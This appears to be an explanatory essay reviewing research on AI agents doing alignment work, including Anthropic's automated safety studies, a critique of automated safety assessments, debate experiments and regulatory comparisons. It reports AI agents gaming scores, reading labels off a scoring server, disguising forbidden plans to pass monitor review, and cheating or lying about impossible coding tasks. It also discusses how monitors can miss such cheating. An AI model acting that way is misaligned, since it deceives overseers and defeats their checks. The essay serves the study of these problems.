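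Chen and colleagues added a test called Petri, in which one AI model (the auditor) invents situations to provoke bad behaviour and another (the judge) grades the result. They used the hidden test to pick a method for each fault, but did not use Petri to choose anything, so Petri gave a cleaner measurement. The methods made the models safer for almost every fault and conversation length, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, the auditor and the judge were both Claude models, like the agents. If Claude models share a blind spot, for example about what counts as deceptive, the methods could exploit it and Petri would not detect this.

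### Costs that the capability check let through

A model that refuses every request would be safe but useless, so the team rejected any method that significantly reduced a model's scores on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. However, these tests used only 200 or 300 questions each, and a method failed only if the drop was more than about 11 to 13 points.

Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and five of the drops were between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop alone was small enough to be chance. If the ten results were independent, all ten would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. They were not fully independent, since several faults shared a model and every test used the same prompts, but together they suggest that the training did some harm. Chen and colleagues write that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying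 that capability is unchanged".

### The comparison with human researchers

The team asked 28 alignment researchers, who had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. However, Anthropic says that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Each person had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The team acknowledges that this inflates the agents' score and does not treat the comparison as direct.

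The agents have a clearer advantage in cost. Each agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the computing time for training, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's work.

The team also compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, perhaps because the agents had all read the same literature. Their methods rarely differed much from published ones. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

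### Stated reasons and attempts to cheat

Before training, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method and the motivation for it. The system froze this paper before anyone saw a result, so the agent could not change its account to fit the result. This resembles the European rule that companies must freeze a model before a pivotal trial, but it is weaker in one respect, because the papers made no predictions that the results could contradict.

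One AI monitor checked each method's code for forbidden data, and another checked that the paper matched the code. Reviewers can use the code to check whether a method is described accurately, but they can learn little from it about the agent's motives. In eight cases, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan as something innocent. One planned to copy the pattern of a sycophancy benchmark and reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" by varying the wording. A reviewer who saw only the finished paper would have read a plausible rationale that the agent had written to get past review.

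Another monitor read every agent's full record after the runs and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. One such entry reached the top three for its fault, but none became a reported result.

The 2.4% is a minimum, because it counts only the cheating that the monitor caught. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and relied partly on their written reasoning. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, since this model's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but warns that future models' reasoning may not.

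### Safeguards borrowed from other sciences

| Safeguard | April study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld data | Agents had no labels, but unlimited scoring let them extract some | A hidden test for each fault |
| Prospective test | Two ideas tried on new subjects, and one on a commercial model | Fresh situations invented by Petri |
| Independent replication | None by another team | None by another team |
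| Human reading of the method | The researchers read and understood the main ideas | AI monitors read every method, and the frozen papers let people check |

The August study improved on the April one mainly by hiding its test data properly and by fixing each method's description in advance. Both teams released their code, so others can repeat the work. Until somebody does, the evidence comes from two overlapping groups at one company, which also makes the agents, the monitors and the Petri judge. A team elsewhere could rerun the winning methods and audit the results with a different company's model or with human auditors. The reruns would take little compute, since each method trains in half an hour on a single chip.

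Human reading is the hardest of these to scale. A few researchers can read the ten winning methods closely, but not 1,601. Reading only the winners is reasonable for deciding which methods to use, but it would not show how the agents had searched, so the complete records matter too.

### Can more alignment problems be given a score?

Wen and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing ideas to designing good measurements. If agents are cheap enough to run that they can try everything, people can spend their time deciding what to score. They also question whether agents need good research taste, since agents might find the same answers without it by making many varied attempts.

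Supporters of this view have proposed ways to handle problems that do not yet have a score. Chen and colleagues suggest that when someone discovers a new kind of bad behaviour, an automated system could turn a few examples into a realistic test whose score agents could then optimise. They also propose training a model to forecast the faults of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier generations. For vaguer questions, Anthropic suggests that a general solution to the weak-to-strong problem could help train agents to judge work that people find hard to grade.

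In one experiment that took a step towards practical use, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts over 60 hours closed 65% of the safety gap using only about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the released version.

That result is impressive, but it is easy to read too much into it. Petri was an independent test in the main experiment, whereas here it supplied the score that the agent optimised. The released model's training also had to address many problems besides the ten faults, so it was not aimed only at this score.

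The main objection to this approach is that a score is a proxy for what people want. They want a model that does not deceive them, but the benchmark only measures whether it deceives in a particular set of situations. The harder an agent works to raise the score, the more likely it is to find methods that improve the score without improving the behaviour. The April agents did this openly when they read labels off the scoring server, but it could also happen unintentionally, if a method teaches a model to behave well only in situations that resemble a test.

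In the August study, Petri results tended to improve as benchmark scores rose, so the benchmarks measured more than performance on their own tests. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise, which supports using several. But methods with similar benchmark scores could still behave differently. In two extra runs, the team accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. These matched or beat the ordinary methods on the benchmarks, but under Petri they did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

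Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies and that they did not check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks. They add that some faults may appear only when an agent works for days. Each attempt to fix such a fault would take far longer than 30 minutes, so agents could try far fewer methods, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

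Better benchmarks would reduce this problem but would not remove another limit of the weak-to-strong score. The researchers could calculate PGR only because they had the correct labels and knew how well the strong model could perform when trained on them. People supervising a model that knows more than they do would not have those labels. They would have to choose a training method based on how well it worked on questions they could already answer, and hope that it also works on the rest.

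## Judging whether an AI is safe from research done by AI

Before a company deploys a new AI system, somebody has to judge whether it is safe. No single benchmark score can settle that, so the judgement rests on many separate pieces of research, and AI agents may soon do most of them. Four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that automating this research could lead to safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong, even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

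### How an assessment could be wrong without sabotage

The argument starts from a plan that several researchers have proposed. A company builds an AI agent that can do alignment research and confirms that it is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The agent and human researchers then study how to align a slightly more capable successor. They combine their findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor is not scheming. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the successor, which then helps research how to align the next agent. People hand over more of the research to AI with each generation.

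This plan would fail if an early agent were scheming and sabotaged the research. It would also fail if nobody found a way to align the next agent, though people would know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set these cases aside and worry about unnoticed mistakes in the research, which could lead the company to deploy a scheming agent while confident that it is safe.

Such mistakes are likely because researchers cannot directly measure what they care about. A company can't put a powerful AI somewhere it could do serious harm just to see whether it does. So researchers use indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models deliberately given a fault, and probes that read a network's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much each result reveals about the new agent. For example, a probe that detects most lies in a small model may not work on a larger one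 with different training.

Bowkis and colleagues call this kind of judgement a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear criterion of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Most people couldn't define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but they recognise buses reliably, so they can correct an AI that gets one wrong. Experts are much less reliable at judging what an experiment implies. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, although they had no good evidence for it.

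Fuzzy judgements are also hard to separate from routine work. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build each test, how to interpret an ambiguous transcript and what to report. Even if people write the final assessment, it will depend on many small choices the agent made. And if developers train agents on flawed human judgements, the agents will probably learn the same flaws, which human reviewers will tend to miss.

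### Why reviewers may miss more than they do in human work

Human alignment research has undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors in agents' research will be harder to find:

- Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. This removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.
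- Agents that share weights, training data and training methods are likely to make the same mistakes as each other.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers may not see how the findings depend on one another.
- A method for aligning a superhuman AI may rest on arguments that nobody can follow.

Anthropic's August study gives some support to two of these reasons. Nearly all of its agents' methods for reducing sycophancy relied on one published technique, and the agents made far more attempts than people could read closely.

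The evidence that the errors are hard to spot is weaker. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures show that agents produce misleading work when they cannot do the job, but testers could easily catch it because they knew the task was impossible. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch and expect this to change as the work gets harder. Experts also found plenty of faults in the two agent-run studies that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned, but they already knew the questions well, and a reviewer of a new safety claim would not.

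The worry about arguments that nobody can follow is still a prediction. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that an AI can produce such an argument. Lean's kernel could check that proof, but no program can check the claim that a model that is honest in tests will also be honest in use.

### No safe way to learn from a mistake

Science often makes progress even when individual researchers judge poorly, because they build on a wrong idea until something fails and then revise it. For example, physicists gave up the aether after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905. This process works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology.

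Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot rely on this process, because the first sign of a mistaken assessment might be a catastrophe. In the antibiotic search, by contrast, if the network had proposed worthless compounds, the laboratory would have found out within days and wasted some assays.

The argument applies to faults that stay hidden until a system is able to do serious harm. It does not apply to faults like flattering users or cheating on coding tasks, because people notice these and the developer can try to fix them. Nobody knows how common hidden faults are, but they are the ones a safety assessment most needs to rule out.

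### Ten findings that share an assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if each finding behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an agent has written ten papers, each with some evidence that its successor is not scheming. All ten assume the same theory of AI behaviour, so if that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading. Findings that can all be wrong for the same reason are called correlated evidence, and they provide weaker support than the same number of independent findings.

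Bowkis and colleagues give no numbers, but the effect can be large. Suppose each finding is three times as likely if the successor is safe as if it is dangerous. If the findings are independent, their ratios multiply, so ten findings favour safety by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. Someone who started at even odds would put the chance of danger at about 0.002%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a dangerous system would produce the same ten findings as often as a safe one. The combined ratio is then

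1 / (0.9/59,049 + 0.1) ≈ 10

The denominator is the probability that a dangerous system produces all ten findings, relative to a safe one. This is tiny if the assumption holds. If the assumption fails, dangerous and safe systems are equally likely to produce the findings, so the 10% chance of failure accounts for nearly all of the denominator. Starting from even odds, the chance of danger is now 9%, more than 5,000 times the earlier figure.

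| Number of findings | Ratio if independent | Chance of danger | Ratio with the shared assumption | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 2.5 | 29% |
| 3 | 27 | 3.6% | 7.5 | 12% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.002% | 10 | 9% |
| 100 | About 5 × 10⁴⁷ | Almost zero | 10 | 9% |

The ratio can never exceed 10, however many papers the agents write, and most of the benefit comes from the first three. Examining the assumption itself would be far more useful, because reducing its chance of failure from 10% to 1% raises the ratio to about 100 and lowers the chance of danger to 1%. As with laboratory replication, it is best to vary whatever is most likely to be wrong. Basing five findings on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, each with a 10% chance of failure, would do almost as well as reducing a single assumption's chance of failure to 1%.

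Reassuring results should also make people somewhat more suspicious of the assumption, because a broken method gives such results even when the system is dangerous, which a working method rarely does. In this example, ten reassuring results raise the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 18%.

Discounting each AI-written paper separately doesn't solve the problem, even if people already trust AI-written research less than human research. Suppose a reader starts at even odds and treats each finding as only 1.5 times as likely if the AI is safe as if it isn't. After ten findings, she would still arrive at odds of 58 to 1 in favor of safety. She has to discount the whole set, and to do that she needs to know what the papers have in common.

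It may be difficult to tell whether papers depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can do so even when no two of them seem related, and that the pattern of dependence can change suddenly if a new agent gains an ability that earlier research assumed it lacked. They suggest using a Bayesian belief network, a tool from safety engineering that maps how uncertain claims depend on each other, but this helps only with connections that somebody has noticed. An agent could instead pick a few key papers for people to combine, but then the assessment would depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

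### Judging the research or the researcher

About a year before this paper, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which judges a piece of research by its content, from process-focused evaluation, which judges the person or system that produced it. For example, a reader can check a string theory textbook's accuracy by working through the physics, or by looking into the peer review and the reputations of the professors who wrote it.

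Most people judge a claim and its source at the same time. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because few people could invent such a story. If the suspect were superintelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. A manager's checks might catch every accidental bug in an employee's code but miss one the employee hid on purpose, so the checks are enough only if the manager also has reason to trust the employee.

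Researchers usually know that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but they have to establish this for an AI, either by studying its behavior on tasks they can check or by examining its internal activity. Carlsmith suggests that if people could tell that an AI was trying its hardest to help, they would have strong evidence for its work even where they could not judge the work directly. That seems too optimistic for the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe. Their agents are not scheming and may be doing their best, but they still make mistakes, as physicists did when they sincerely believed in the aether.

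How hard it is to evaluate research also depends on the field. Carlsmith describes three broad kinds.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment | Human track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Whether a clear measure improved | Lowering a model's rate of sycophancy | Easiest to judge |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether a weak model can supervise a strong one | Fairly strong |
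| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Identifying new threats, or building an overall case for safety | Weak |

Carlsmith argues for optimism because a lot of alignment research is normal science, and in some ways easier than biology or physics. Researchers can examine every part of a model, change it and rerun experiments at computer speed. They also don't have to evaluate superhuman work at first, because agents as good as the best human experts would already speed up the research enormously. Companies also have commercial reasons to get better at evaluating research in general, because they want to automate other sciences.

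Once agents can do empirical research well, people could use them to improve how they evaluate conceptual research. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reach the right answers. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of assistance help people find them.

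Carlsmith thinks this gives people "a real shot" but sees several ways they could fail. There may be too little time, data or money. A mistake in a safety assessment might not allow a second attempt, whereas in most sciences it leads to a failed experiment. Carlsmith also accepts that combining different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk is partly conceptual work.

The two works disagree less than their titles suggest. Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues all expect agents to be useful for experiments, and all see the final assessment as harder. They differ mainly on whether methods that work on questions with known answers will also work on that assessment. Carlsmith's approach is convincing for individual findings, since people can measure how often an AI-assisted reviewer judges them correctly. It is less convincing for combining findings, because a good record on separate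 questions doesn't show that someone can tell which errors tend to occur together. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing that skill directly by having agents forecast groups of related events.

### Training agents on tasks that people can check

Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to make agents reliable at fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. One is generalisation, in which developers train an agent on something they can check and hope the skill carries over. For example, they might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a new experiment that reveals whether a model is honest.

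The two tasks look similar, and an agent that learned the first might well come to understand what makes models lie. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict the results of bad tests. Developers also can't directly check whether the skill has carried over to the second task, because they would have to evaluate the work they find hard to evaluate. A good enough theory of how AI systems generalise would make this check unnecessary, but no such theory exists yet.

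Carlsmith suggests an indirect check for work that people can't grade. If people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. The evidence is stronger if nothing important changes between levels 2 and 3, but people who can't grade level 3 may not know whether that is true.

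Results so far are mixed. Anthropic's April study showed that a method developed on one subject can help on a second and do harm on a third. Some people cite AI's progress in writing as evidence that training on checkable tasks improves performance on fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing well enough to train on it directly, so this progress is weak evidence about tasks that people judge badly.

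### Debate and other help for human judges

The alternative is scalable oversight, methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Many of them split a hard question into parts that are easier to judge. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The judge may then have to settle only the one point that decides the disagreement. Geoffrey Irving, who led the 2018 paper that introduced debate, also co-wrote the 2026 critique with three others.

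*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten subjects that few people know much about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI instead argued for one answer and took questions, a setup known as consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

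This is a modest success for debate. Guessing would be right half the time, so a debate that only confused the participants would still have raised their accuracy from 41% towards 50%. The percentages imply 92 participants, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. Weighted voting by groups did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Developers would like AI models to judge most debates, since people cannot judge enough of them. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help.

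*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results, based on coding and logic tasks that a program could grade. Debate helped when the AI critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

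That finding is encouraging for code, where a judge who is told about a bug can look for it. It is less encouraging for safety assessments, because the judge may have no way to check a critic's objection that an experiment on a small model is irrelevant to a large one.

Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point. Splitting up a safety assessment produces questions that experts will disagree about, such as how relevant a particular experiment is to whether the next agent is scheming. The split is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true. They also doubt that existing methods can recombine the parts. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, but the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, as in the example of the ten findings. They want researchers to develop methods that account for this,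 and suggest having agents periodically condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies that people could check closely.

Even in its current form, adversarial review, in which a second AI is told to find faults in the first AI's report, is probably better than reading the report alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer. In earlier experiments, many human judges in that position made mistakes because the AI had obscured the relevant evidence. A manager who reads a safety assessment written by a single AI faces the same risk, and adding a second AI would cost little.

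### What drug regulators have that AI developers lack

Drug regulators also make high-stakes decisions about products that nobody fully understands. They have several advantages that people assessing an AI system mostly lack.

| | Drug approval | Safety assessment of a new AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staged exposure | Dozens of volunteers, then hundreds of patients, then thousands | Companies can limit users and permissions, but limits also hide what the system would do without them |
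| Outcome measures | Deaths, symptoms and other effects on patients | Tests that stand in for behaviour in real use |
| Independent judge | A regulator that can demand evidence and refuse approval | Mainly the company's own staff |
| Withdrawal after approval | Stops further patients from taking the drug | Stops the system, but not the effects of research it has already done |

Staged exposure works for drugs because a volunteer's liver reacts the same way whether 50 or 50,000 people are taking the drug. An AI's behaviour may depend on what it is able to do, so good behaviour without access to anything important doesn't establish how it would behave with that access. The first stage may also not be the safest. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the most capable systems now help to develop other AI systems inside the companies that build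 them.

Drug trials often begin with indirect measures too. The drug ziritaxestat did well on one such measure in a small trial, then failed in two large ones. Nobody can run the equivalent of those large trials for a dangerous AI, so assessing its safety is more like approving a drug on early results.

The lack of an independent judge is a matter of law and policy, so governments could change it without any scientific advance. According to Pistillo and colleagues, senior company staff still decide whether to deploy a system, and companies voluntarily disclose how much of their research and review they have handed to AI, each using its own measures. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50 of those, or roughly one in a million of all transcripts. These checks look for harmful behaviour rather than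 bad research, but the figures show how little of the agents' work people see.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which studies the risk of AI systems escaping human control, say that companies expect AI agents to be developing their successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. They propose that a US government centre set a minimum standard for what companies report. This would give officials better information, but not the FDA's power to refuse approval.

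Withdrawing an AI is also less effective than withdrawing a drug. Regulators can take a harmful drug off the market, and it has no influence on how they judge the next one. Under the plan that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each agent helps to assess its successor, so a company that withdrew a faulty agent would have to recheck all the research the agent had contributed to, including the case for any system already built on it. Small risks would also add up. If each of five generations had an independent 9% chance of being dangerous, there would be a 38% chance that at least one was.

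AI researchers have an advantage over drug regulators because they can run the same model a million times, then change one detail and run it again. No drug trial can do this with a patient. Repeated testing makes rare faults much easier to find, provided that the tests resemble real use.

### Replies to the argument

Chen and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's August study, cite the argument as a reason to begin with known faults that have benchmarks. They consider this work comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". A benchmark is a good way to tell whether a method improved a score, but a person still has to decide whether it measures the fault that matters. This is one of the fuzzy judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues. In another version of the study, with the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate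 Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen's team accepts that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Engineers who test computer chips and self-driving cars use coverage-driven verification, in which they list the kinds of situation a system could face, generate tests for them, and measure how much of the list the tests have covered. In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), an engineer who helped originate the method argues that many alignment faults resemble ordinary bugs and that such tools can help find them, but is much less confident about strategic deception.

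This could make one part of the problem easier to supervise. "Have we tested the situations that matter?" is a vague question, but a coverage measure lets people answer part of it by counting. It would not show whether good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere, or how to combine findings that share an assumption. The engineer expects the method to help least with AI systems that pursue hidden goals, which are the systems Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with.

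Others think the plan is a mistake. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) says full automation of alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does the research would be the last alignment work people ever did. It calls relying on such a system a "Hail Mary", though better than nothing if companies are going to let AI build its own successors anyway. It also argues that people need to stay involved because leading models have recently failed in ways researchers may not have clearly anticipated.

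The objection is strongest against a plan in which people stop checking altogether. Carlsmith describes a less extreme plan, in which agents continue the research while people evaluate it as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. This would keep people involved without slowing the agents down, but it would protect them only from problems they can still find.
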